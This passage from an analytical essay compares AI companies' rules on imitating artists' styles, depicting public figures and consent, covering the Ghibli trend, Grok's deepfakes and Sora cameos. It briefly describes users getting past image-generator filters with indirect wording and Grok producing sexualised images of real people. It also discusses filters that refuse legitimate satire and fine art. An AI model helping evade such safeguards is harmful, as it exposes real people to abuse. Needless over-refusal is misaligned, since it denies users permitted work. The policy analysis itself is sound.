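In practice, OpenAI decides how to apply the clause. It reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, though users can appeal. Outsiders can't freely test how the company applies the clause, because the same policy bans unsolicited safety testing.

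Google often has to judge a user's intentions before the user has written any caption, so its reviewers need signs they can detect early. The help page on enforcement of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of an attempt to violate privacy, without mentioning deception. A user could therefore comply with the impersonation clause by labelling everything and still attract the attention of Google's systems or staff. This need not lead to a penalty, because Google distinguishes signs of misuse from confirmed violations, but it makes it harder to predict from the rule's text how Google will apply it.

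A test of possible confusion is easier for a developer to apply than a test of intent, because a reviewer can look at the picture or listen to the song. But people who meant no harm can also break a rule based on possible confusion. Under OpenAI's clause, for example, the prankster with the unlabelled recording can do so without meaning to fool anyone.

### The four requests under three policies

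OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's general rules all allow the slow ballad and the foggy harbour without anyone's consent. The angry speech is riskier, even though it imitates no one, because OpenAI bans the use of its services for political campaigning and lobbying. A lobbyist who asked for a speech against closing a port could break that policy without mentioning any senator.

A request for the style by name is also acceptable under all three, with conditions. The ballad must not turn out to have Farrant's voice, the harbour must not copy a particular painting, and the user must not attribute the typed speech to the senator. OpenAI's restriction on politics still applies to the speech. Microsoft's rule on personas matters if the user goes on to build an app. Writing one speech in the senator's manner needs no consent, but a chatbot that answers questions as the senator does. (The instructions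 that companies give their chat models can impose further limits.)

The three companies differ most over labelled, recognisable imitation. Google's impersonation clause allows the song in Farrant's voice, although its ban on violating other people's rights could still apply to a seller who needed her written consent under New York law. Whether OpenAI allows the song depends on whether the label counts. Microsoft probably forbids it, because its ban on impersonation without consent doesn't require deception. The user could argue that an openly labelled song impersonates nobody, and Microsoft's code doesn't define impersonation.

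All three policies allow the labelled painting because it contains nobody's face or voice. Google allows the recording of the senator if the label is clear and the speech isn't otherwise misleading. OpenAI might allow it, and Microsoft forbids it even with the senator's permission.

All three prohibit passing the imitation off as real, without needing a special rule about likeness. OpenAI's ban on deceit and fraud covers the fake single, the lost canvas and the leaked speech. Google also forbids users from trying to deceive people by claiming that a human alone created something, which applies well to the canvas. Microsoft bars customers from generating content to mislead people about whether its generative services made it. A painter whose style these policies let anyone imitate can therefore still object, on much the same terms as Farrant, when someone sells the imitation under the painter's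 name.

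## Can users ask for pictures in a living artist's style?

The general usage policies let anyone imitate a painter, but some companies have narrower rules for pictures. In 2023 OpenAI began refusing requests for the style of a living artist, though it is unclear whether it still does. Anthropic has told one of its models not to draw particular works and characters, but to offer something in a similar style instead. Adobe bars people from using artists' names in the prompts for AI pictures they sell on its stock marketplace.

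### OpenAI's refusal

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (3 October 2023) describes an image generator that the company was adding to ChatGPT. The model could produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt included the artist's name, and OpenAI acknowledged that this worried people in the creative community. The company added a refusal for any request for an image in the style of a living artist and promised to keep a list of living artists' names to block.

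Both safeguards apply to the written request. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 turned what users typed into a prompt for the image generator DALL·E 3, so GPT-4 could decline first, and text filters could look for blocked names. OpenAI also used software to check finished pictures for sexual content and public figures, but didn't describe any such check for artists' styles.

The refusal doesn't cover dead artists. OpenAI illustrated its section on artists' styles with a prompt for "a Picasso-inspired cat", beside the same prompt without Picasso's name. It gave no reason for limiting the refusal to living artists. A likely reason is that a living artist can still lose commissions to an imitation. Copyright law can't be the reason, since it doesn't protect style and it protects works for decades after an artist dies.

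OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published on 25 March, repeated the refusal for a new image generator built into the GPT-4o model. OpenAI called this a "conservative approach with this version" while it learned how the creative community used the tool. The addendum doesn't mention the list of names. It relaxes OpenAI's rules on pictures of public figures, so the company seems to have kept the refusal for artists deliberately.

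### The Studio Ghibli pictures

The new generator could restyle an uploaded photograph, and users soon turned their own photos into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro* (eWeek, *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli version of himself his profile picture on X and, according to the technology site Techyes, encouraged his followers to make him a new one. A *Lord of the Rings* trailer in the same style went viral, according to The Decoder.

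These pictures looked like a breach of OpenAI's rule, so the company explained the rule. It would still refuse "the style of individual living artists" but allow "broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* describes the same distinction.

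eWeek's headline, that OpenAI had halted the trend, is hard to square with that statement. The article relied on the refusal in the addendum, which OpenAI had already announced for DALL·E 3 in 2023. Some users did get refusals, though. When The Decoder tried Ghibli requests, some produced copyright warnings and others produced pictures. It suspected that the warnings came from the language model's own habits and that OpenAI had not intended them.

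OpenAI's reasons for allowing studio styles are less clear than the rule itself. The addendum mentions "creative freedom" as a general aim. One could also argue that a studio's look is the work of many people, so asking for Ghibli's style is closer to asking for a genre or school, such as Impressionism, than to asking for a named painter's style.

That argument is difficult to accept because the look people usually associate with Studio Ghibli is Hayao Miyazaki's. He co-founded the studio and directed both of the films that eWeek used to explain what people were making, and Techyes pointed out that he was still alive at the time. Ghibli has other looks, such as that of Isao Takahata's *My Neighbors the Yamadas*, which resembles a newspaper comic strip. But although OpenAI refused requests for "Miyazaki's style", a user could get much the same picture by asking for "Ghibli style".

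Whether this is inconsistent depends on the purpose of the refusal. If OpenAI wanted to protect living artists from imitation, the refusal failed in its best-known case, the Ghibli pictures. If it only wanted to stop people from prompting with a living artist's name, those pictures are no problem, because nobody had to type "Miyazaki". The cards give some support to the narrower purpose, since both say the problem arises when a prompt contains an artist's name. But the refusal they announce covers an artist's style, with or without the name.

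It can also be hard to tell an artist from a studio. Suppose our invented painter of foggy harbours hires two assistants and starts signing the canvases with a studio's name. The pictures look the same as before, and the painter still depends on them for a living. It's unclear from OpenAI's statement whether the refusal would still cover the painter's style.

### Does OpenAI still refuse?

OpenAI has replaced the 2025 generator several times. Its cards from April 2026 (*ChatGPT Images 2.0*) and September (version 2.5) describe similar filters, and the September card doesn't mention artists' styles. OpenAI advertises changing an image's style as one of the product's strengths. It tested the safeguards on categories such as violence, hate and political content, but the categories it names don't include imitating artists.

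ChatGPT may still refuse these requests. Filters can apply more detailed rules than a company publishes, and in March 2026 OpenAI was still blocking audio prompts meant to imitate living artists in its video generator. But the clearest public statements of the rule for pictures date from March 2025, and the addendum tied it to one version of one product. Painters can find out whether ChatGPT will imitate them today only by trying it. Even then, a refusal could come from the chat model's own tendencies rather than a company rule, as The Decoder suspected in the Ghibli case.

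### Anthropic's rule for drawings

Anthropic has no specialist image generator, but its model Claude can draw by writing code, for example in SVG, a common format that describes a picture as shapes and colours. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September 2026, restricts these drawings. It tells the model not to reproduce a specific artwork, book cover, poster or logo, and not to draw a known character, even in a new pose, colour scheme or style.

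The model has to judge a request by "what the finished picture would add up to", whatever words the user chooses. In one of Anthropic's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. The parent doesn't name Sonic, the video game character, but the model recognises the description, declines, and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead.

The second example is more useful for understanding style. A user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* as an SVG, matched as closely as possible. In the model answer, Claude declines because the cover art is Eric Carle's and the caterpillar is a protected character, so a repainted or rearranged version would still show Carle's caterpillar. Claude offers instead to make an original picture-book cover "in a similar spirit", with "bold, bright, hand-painted colors and simple friendly shapes" and a creature and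 title of its own invention. It also offers to discuss the original's composition, palette and typography.

If the user accepts an original cover, the drawing must not include the caterpillar's signature elements or any of the real names. Claude must also decline requests to make the drawing more like Carle's, and it must not explain what changes would do that. If it granted such requests, a patient user could reproduce the real cover through a series of small corrections.

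"Bold, bright, hand-painted colors and simple friendly shapes" is a loose but fair description of Carle's style, so Anthropic is offering some of the style as a substitute for the work, whereas OpenAI's refusal covers the style itself. That refusal applies only to living artists, so it wouldn't cover Carle, who died in 2021. Anthropic's rule depends on whether a work is in the public domain, not on whether the artist is alive. Claude may therefore draw a foggy harbour in our living painter's manner as long as it doesn't reproduce a particular canvas.

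Applying this rule takes judgement. Carle built his pictures from pieces of hand-painted tissue paper, so the painted texture is part of his general style, but it is also one of the first things people notice about the caterpillar. Anthropic's example permits "hand-painted colors" and forbids the work's "signature features", but gives no method for telling them apart.

The rule was new in Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the instructions with those for the previous model, Fable 5. He noticed that a strict new section on lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He guessed that the company added the section on drawings because Claude had become good enough at SVG for copying to matter. Both explanations are plausible, but they are Willison's, not Anthropic's.

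Willison also tried the hedgehog request and got a drawing of a skateboarding axolotl, introduced in almost the same words as in the instructions. His test shows that the model can follow an example in its instructions, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a character or book cover that the instructions don't mention.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these instructions apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. The instructions also vary by model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the instructions of 9 November for a different model, and they have no rule on drawings. They tell Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and a picture of a caterpillar is very unlikely to create one.

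Anthropic may still use the rule. Opus 5 isn't its newest model, and the November instructions list Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as available. Anthropic can also send Claude an "ip_reminder" during a conversation, presumably about intellectual property, and Willison found signs that other parts of Claude's instructions are unpublished. Two people using different Claude models could get different answers to the same request.

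### What Adobe lets people sell

Adobe Stock is a marketplace where contributors sell pictures, including AI-generated ones. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated on 11 June 2026, bans artists' names from the prompts, titles and keywords of generated pictures. It also bans phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of".

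The ban covers every artist, living or dead, so a contributor couldn't sell OpenAI's Picasso-inspired cat there if the prompt contained Picasso's name. Photographs and illustrations made without AI can mention an artist where this is relevant to editorial use, but AI-generated pictures can't.

Adobe can check an image's title and keywords, but it often can't see what a contributor typed into another company's generator. Checking titles and keywords still matters to artists, because a buyer who searches the marketplace for Yayoi Kusama, one of Adobe's own examples, should not find a page of AI imitations filed under her name. Kelly McKernan had that problem with Google's search results.

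Adobe's general guidelines and the policies of Google and Midjourney set no such limit on style. Around the time of the Ghibli pictures, The Decoder reported that Grok 3, from the company then called xAI, placed almost no restrictions on image generation. People who run a downloaded image model themselves can usually leave out the developer's filters, so a list of blocked names gives artists little protection in that case.

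### Checking the name or checking the picture

The table applies the wording of the three rules to the same five requests. The products themselves may behave differently.

| Request | OpenAI's refusal (March 2025) | Anthropic's drawing rule (September 2026) | Adobe Stock's rule (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harbour "in the style of" a living painter | Refuses | Allows, unless it copies a particular work | Rejects |
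| The same look, described without the name | Refuses in principle, but a name filter would miss it | Allows, unless it copies a particular work | Accepts, if the title and keywords name no artist |
| A Picasso-inspired cat | Allows | Allows, unless it copies a particular work | Rejects |
| A family photo "in the style of" Studio Ghibli | Allows | Allows, without Ghibli's characters | Rejects |
| The cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* | Doesn't apply, because Carle is dead | Refuses and offers an original | Rejects |

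A rule based on names is simple to apply and easy for users to understand. Its main weakness is that people can describe what they want without using the name. OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that they could get pictures of public figures by using suggestive key words, and that "red liquid" could stand in for "blood" in a prompt. OpenAI concluded that filtering prompts was not enough for such cases. It didn't report a similar test for artists, but the cat prompt without Picasso's name shows how a user might try.

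A user can also upload a picture of one of the painter's canvases and ask for another harbour like it. A name filter would miss that request because it doesn't include the painter's name. The filter's list also covers only the artists someone thought to add, and someone has to keep track of who is still alive.

The same kind of rule can also block people who are entitled to use the style. If the painter asks ChatGPT for a rough sketch in their own style, the request contains the same name as an imitator's would. Neither of OpenAI's cards mentions an exception for artists who request their own style.

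Checking the finished picture catches imitations made from descriptions or uploaded images, at least when the model recognises the result. Sonic is easy to recognise because he has a fixed design that millions of people know. The work of a painter with a small local following is much harder, since the model may never have learned to recognise it. Such a rule is therefore likely to protect famous artists best, even though a user could imitate an obscure one by uploading a few examples.

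A filter on style could also block too much. Many people paint foggy harbours in muted oils, and some of their pictures will look like our painter's by coincidence. Rejecting everything with that look would give one artist control over a small genre. Software can score how similar two pictures are, but someone still has to decide what score is too close. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by limiting its rule to works and characters, so the rule doesn't cover imitation of style alone.

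### Do the rules answer artists' objections?

Artists who want protection for style object to cheap imitations that compete with their work and crowd it out of search results. OpenAI has responded partly by refusing requests and partly by pointing to the user's role. In 2023 it wrote that users' inputs influence the result "as with other creative tools", and it recommended checking pictures more carefully for copyright and trademark problems before using them commercially. It also admitted that it couldn't anticipate every combination of words that might cause trouble. A user who asks for an imitation and then sells it does bear much of the responsibility, but DALL·E 3, unlike an ordinary brush, came with information about particular painters' work built in.

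Refusing prompts that name a living artist does little to protect that artist from competition. A hotel that wants a cheap picture of a foggy harbour for its lobby can get close to the painter's style with a good description. The exception for studio styles leaves animators and background painters even worse off, because a client can ask openly for the style they are paid to produce. Adobe's rule does more about search results, but only on its own marketplace.

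None of these rules addresses an artist's objection to having their work used for training. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on captioned pictures from public and licensed sources. Blocking a painter's name afterwards makes it harder for users to draw on what the model learned from those pictures, but doesn't remove it from the model.

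## Can users ask for pictures of public figures?

Users who name a painter in a prompt usually want a picture in that painter's style, but those who name a senator usually want a picture of the senator. OpenAI at first tried to block pictures of anyone prominent, and Google's cloud service has a similar block on realistic pictures. In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures who hadn't opted out. xAI (now SpaceXSI) put few limits on its chatbot Grok until January 2026, by which time users had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

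### Blocking anyone prominent

Suppose a satirist wants a realistic picture of our invented senator asleep during the vote on closing the port. In October 2023, ChatGPT would have either refused or removed the senator's name from the prompt before passing it to DALL·E 3. In examples OpenAI published, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James became "A professional basketball player". With the name removed, the satirist would have received a picture of a sleeping politician whom nobody recognised, which would have made weak satire.

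Removing names didn't solve the problem, because an early version sometimes drew public figures the user hadn't named, such as when asked for "a famous pop-star". OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures in a trial of more than 100,000 requests. It then lengthened its list of blocked names and added software to look for public figures in finished pictures. In OpenAI's own test of 500 prompts asking for public figures, the completed system produced no pictures of them.

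Google's block covers less. Businesses can use Google's image and video models through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, which checks requests against a list of safety categories. Under the "Celebrity" category for the video generator Veo, the platform rejects requests for "a photorealistic representation of a prominent person". The entry also mentions an allowlist. Its wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that Google can approve particular projects to make such videos.

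The filter for Gemini's images has the same category. It can reject either the prompt or the finished picture, and Google Cloud gives each kind of rejection its own error code. A customer who typed only "a politician asleep at a desk" could learn from the code that the generator had drawn someone too recognisable. Google's two pages are undated, and neither explains who counts as a celebrity or as prominent.

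The category covers only photorealistic pictures, so a cartoon of the sleeping senator shouldn't fall under it. DALL·E 3's rules had no exception for non-photorealistic pictures. In one of OpenAI's examples, the system removed LeBron James's name from a request for a "masterful digital painting" of him as a jockey.

### Google's three tests

Google's impersonation clause applies only when there is deception, but its celebrity filter applies whenever the software recognises the person. A teacher might want a realistic picture of a senator as a young dockworker for a lesson on spotting fakes, and plan to print "AI-generated" across it. The clause permits this, but the filter blocks it. The filter would also block a request from the senator's own office for a campaign leaflet, unless Google had approved the office's project.

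The celebrity filter also misses some images that the policy forbids. A user who fakes a photograph of a neighbour taking a bribe and sends it to the neighbour's employer clearly breaks the policy, but the filter doesn't block the image because the neighbour isn't a celebrity. Gemini's filters can also block any face, but only if the customer's settings don't allow people in pictures.

Google has a practical reason to accept this. A filter can recognise a face before anyone sees the picture, but it can't detect the user's intentions. Most fake photographs of politicians are useful only if people recognise the politician, so the filter should stop many of them. It also blocks honest requests, so the teacher has to use a cartoon instead.

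People who find a picture of themselves that the filters didn't stop can use a complaint form described on a Google help page. The form covers images and videos that someone else made with the Gemini app without their explicit consent. The person signs in to a personal Google account, then takes a selfie and passes a "liveness check", a test that a live person rather than a photograph is in front of the camera. They give their full legal name and country and upload one image or video. If Google's software classifies the file as not made by Google's AI, they can't submit the form.

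The form excludes many people. Complainants must be at least 18 and live in a region where Google offers selfie verification. The selfie must show that they are the person in the picture, and the help page describes no way for a parent, an agent or an heir to complain instead. The form doesn't accept audio files, so Odile Farrant couldn't use it against a song in her voice. A public figure also has to complain personally about one file at a time, which works poorly for someone whom thousands of strangers are depicting.

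If a complaint succeeds, Google may block or restrict the account of the user who made the picture, but it doesn't remove the picture. It also doesn't update the complainant on the investigation. Anyone who wants illegal content taken down has to use a separate reporting tool.

The form adds a third test, consent, which the impersonation clause doesn't mention. Google's help page says only that making a likeness of someone without their consent "may violate" its policy. If the senator complained about the teacher's labelled picture, Google could agree that the senator hadn't consented and still find that the teacher had broken no rule.

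### Allowing adults who haven't opted out

OpenAI dropped its block on public figures when it launched the GPT-4o image generator. A satirist could now type a senator's name and get a realistic picture of the senator asleep. OpenAI hoped the change would help with "educational, historical, satirical and political speech", and it let public figures opt out.

OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. It also applied its limits on violent, hateful and erotic images to public figures, with stronger safeguards against sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people). These limits depend mainly on what the picture shows, so a user could get a picture of the senator asleep but not a nude one.

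Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang wrote that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for protection and would instead let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" opt out. In the system card, OpenAI offered this only to public figures. The generator probably can't draw an unknown person from a name alone, but it can work from an uploaded photograph of anybody. A commenter on the post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people.

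At first, it wasn't clear how to opt out. BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) asked "Where? How?" and complained that OpenAI should have announced the opt-out list before the launch. By July, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to a form for public figures. Neither that page nor the system card explains what proof of identity OpenAI requires, or whether opting out also blocks cartoons. Neither mentions publishing the names of those who have opted out, so a satirist who is refused a picture of a senator can't easily tell whether the senator opted out or the filter blocked the request by mistake.

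Under the July page's stricter rule for photographs, users may not edit an image of any real individual without that person's "explicit consent". The satirist could therefore ask for the sleeping senator by name without permission, but couldn't upload a press photograph and ask ChatGPT to close the senator's eyes, even if the two pictures were much the same. Midjourney's terms make a similar distinction. The distinction makes more sense for private people, because a stranger usually needs only a photograph to depict them.

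Perhaps few public figures have used the opt-out form. When the generator launched, Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o image generation* whether there would be a "stampede" to opt out. Two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed in a commentary that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. An opt-out protects only people who hear about it, and someone who has never used ChatGPT has little reason to look for the form.

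### Does the opt-out still exist?

It is unclear whether the opt-out still applies in late 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and its September card for version 2.5 neither repeat nor withdraw it, and OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy doesn't mention it.

These documents suggest that OpenAI has become more cautious. Both cards warn that more realistic pictures could lead to more convincing deepfakes, including "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people", and state that such images violate the usage policy. A senator doesn't consent by failing to fill in an opt-out form, so on the strict reading of the policy's likeness clause, the realistic picture of the sleeping senator breaks the policy even if ChatGPT agrees to make it.

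OpenAI's safety tests may also be a problem for satirists. In September, OpenAI listed "religious satire" and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the categories it said its safeguards should protect against. A satirical picture of a senator sleeping through a vote is fabricated and could be compromising. OpenAI doesn't explain how it distinguishes such satire from a smear, so satirists can't tell from the published rules whether ChatGPT will make the picture.

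### How Grok's limits followed the harm

The Decoder suggested that competition from less restricted generators such as Grok may have pushed OpenAI to loosen its rules in March 2025. Grok's looser restrictions turned out to matter less than its availability inside X, Elon Musk's social network, where people post photographs of themselves and their families.

In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. A stranger could take an ordinary picture from someone's post, have Grok sexualise it and circulate the result on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour, according to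 The Decoder. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also limited image generation to paying subscribers, which it said would help it hold people who abused Grok accountable (Newswav, *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*). X separately blocked the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis, but only for users in places where such pictures were illegal.

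The restrictions had gaps from the start. They reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant on X, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that Ofcom welcomed the new limits but kept its investigation open. In February the UK's privacy regulator announced its own investigation; the EU and California were already investigating, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*.

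Five months later, a WIRED investigation found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok, including dozens of sexualised images and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered the investigation, and InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) gives more detail. The people shown included celebrities and a member of Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and some of the images looked like real photographs. Users had got around the limits by describing scenes indirectly, much as OpenAI's testers had done with DALL·E 3 in 2023. Canada's privacy commissioner had also published preliminary findings that xAI might have broken federal law by not building in proper safeguards from the outset, and had seen no evidence that the new restrictions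 worked.

xAI has also tried to hold users responsible. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. A lawsuit may deter other users, but it comes after the images exist. Virginia and Oregon are suing the companies behind Grok instead. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains. Oregon goes further and argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Neither case has been decided.

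In the EU, a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed it. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, yet X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material on X as "low risk". The European Commission was still investigating. In Britain, Ofcom warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and it published another update on its Grok investigation in October.

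A user can still ask Grok for the picture of the sleeping senator. The January limits concerned revealing clothing, and an obvious, openly labelled joke about a politician probably complies with SpaceXSI's written policy. Publishing the same picture as a news photograph would break that policy.

The Grok images also show why a rule against deception isn't enough to protect real people. When a stranger uses AI to undress a woman in a picture, labeling the picture as AI-generated doesn't help her, because it humiliates her even if everybody knows it is fake. A block on pictures of celebrities wouldn't protect her either, unless she were famous. Google needs its separate ban on intimate images made without consent for cases like hers.

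### Satire and control

An opt-out lets public figures block jokes about themselves. The senator can fill in the form because the sleeping picture is unflattering, and the politicians who most deserve mockery may be the quickest to object. American law gives public figures no general power to block parody. Jang acknowledged that news and satire can conflict with the interests of the person depicted. She also argued that companies worry too much about hypothetical harms and too little about the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents. An opt-out is still better for satirists than the DALL·E 3 rule, which in effect blocked pictures of all public figures.

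The opposing argument is that satirists never needed image generators. BGR points out that political cartoonists managed without ChatGPT, and that their readers can see that a cartoon is a joke. A picture that looks like a photograph, however, can pass for news. The powerful also use image generators against the powerless. UTS notes that the White House published a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman being detained by an official.

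The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, appealed to consent during the Grok controversy. "Free speech is not the freedom to violate consent," he wrote, in a post quoted by Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing*. His argument is convincing for sexualised images, since satirists don't need them to attack a politician's record. It is less convincing for political images in general, because hardly any politician would consent to being ridiculed.

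In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video generator Sora after his estate complained. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests" but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Taken literally, that principle would let a politician's family control satire of the politician.

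BGR's argument is about realism rather than likeness, and it supports a rule like Google's, which blocks photorealistic pictures but allows cartoons. OpenAI may not follow that distinction consistently. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked for traditional fine art to be treated differently from photorealistic pictures of public figures. The request suggests that artists were being refused pictures nobody would mistake for photographs, although it describes no particular case. Limiting realism does have a drawback, because some jokes depend on a picture briefly looking as if it might be true.

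The two sides also tend to treat public figures as a single group. If Odile Farrant opts out, her fans lose some entertainment and she keeps control of an image she may earn a living from, whereas if the senator opts out, voters lose a way to criticise someone who has power over them. OpenAI wanted one rule for everyone "regardless of their 'status'", as Jang put it, so that its staff wouldn't have to rank people by importance. But it could refuse opt-outs from people who hold or are seeking public office without ranking anyone, because that is a matter of record. Microsoft's business code instead gives politicians and officials the strictest protection of all.

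Some requests would still be difficult after that change. Suppose the satirist asks for a realistic image of the senator accepting an envelope of cash from a port owner. A caption would make the image a comment on campaign donations, but without one it would be a false accusation of bribery. Google's filter would block the image even if it were meant as satire, while OpenAI's March 2025 rule would probably have allowed it, and OpenAI would have dealt with any deception afterwards under its usage policy. Google's choice seems safer for a realistic picture of a specific crime, since the satirist can still draw the scene as a cartoon.

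## How do video generators treat performers, living and dead?

A video generator can imitate a real person's face, voice and movements, and fabricate a whole performance. OpenAI's Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025 with a social app for sharing short clips, could do all of this, and people downloaded the app a million times in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Six months earlier, OpenAI had begun letting ChatGPT draw adult public figures unless they opted out. For Sora, it instead required living people to agree before anyone could put them in a video, but it let users depict the dead without anyone's permission.

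### How people gave and withdrew consent

Anyone who wanted to appear in Sora videos first had to make one short video and audio recording, which the app used to verify their identity and capture their likeness, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes users filming themselves from several angles and speaking to the camera. OpenAI called the result a "cameo", and later a "character".

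The person then chose who could use their cameo. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings: only the person themselves, people they approve, mutual followers, and everyone. They could also add instructions, such as never appearing in political content or always wearing a felt hat. Jake Paul, a boxer and influencer, let the public use his cameo, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*.

Sora users who recorded a cameo could let mutual followers use it. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that Sora notified users when someone made a video with their cameo, and that they could delete the video. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that they could see other people's unpublished drafts containing their cameo and revoke access to it at any time.

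Her control applied only within the Sora app. Deleting the toothpaste video there would not have removed a copy that someone had already saved and posted on another site. OpenAI limited this risk by blocking downloads of drafts that showed someone's character and by watermarking the published videos.

By March 2026, OpenAI also let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that the people in them had agreed (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). Such a declaration is weaker evidence of consent than a recording, which shows that the person took part, because someone with a stranger's photograph could make the same declaration. This is presumably why OpenAI put stricter limits on what these videos could contain than on videos with cameos.

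### Bryan Cranston's face and voice

Sora was supposed to block videos of living people who hadn't recorded a cameo. OpenAI promised in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) that the app would not generate public figures from text, and at launch it also restricted uploads of videos and of realistic pictures of people. Users still made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston reported this to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

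OpenAI's public account doesn't explain how Cranston's likeness got past the safeguards, but the system card suggests one weakness. Sora checked the user's prompt, frames from the finished video, and a transcript of its sound. A transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds, so that check could not have recognised Cranston's. The check on the frames could have identified him, but only if the software was set up to detect his face.

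The card reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless content in that category. It has no figure for how often Sora produced an otherwise innocent video of someone who hadn't agreed to it. Outside testers probed the likeness rules before launch, but OpenAI didn't publish how often they got around them.

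On 20 October, OpenAI and Cranston issued a joint statement with the union, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. According to the statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its safeguards. It promised to handle complaints "expeditiously". Everyone, performer or not, would have the right to decide "how and whether they can be simulated". The parties also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on digital replicas.

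The statement doesn't describe the new safeguards or give outsiders a way to check them, and it leaves "expeditiously" undefined. It calls consent and compensation the foundation of a sustainable industry but doesn't mention paying Cranston or anyone else whose likeness Sora used by mistake. It doesn't mention the dead, and it covers Sora 2 but not ChatGPT's images, for which OpenAI had offered public figures only an opt-out.

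Sean Astin, the union's president, said that the opt-in policy "must be durable" and that he wanted the protections put into law. That seems sensible, since OpenAI had chosen the policy and could drop it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* accused OpenAI of putting launch hype ahead of safeguards and adding restrictions only after a backlash. This is a little unfair in Cranston's case, because OpenAI had its opt-in rule for likenesses from the first day but failed to enforce it. The criticism fits fictional characters better. At launch, Sora could use a studio's characters unless the studio opted out, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* explains. Within days, Sam Altman promised rights holders something "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI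 announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*.

### A different rule for the dead

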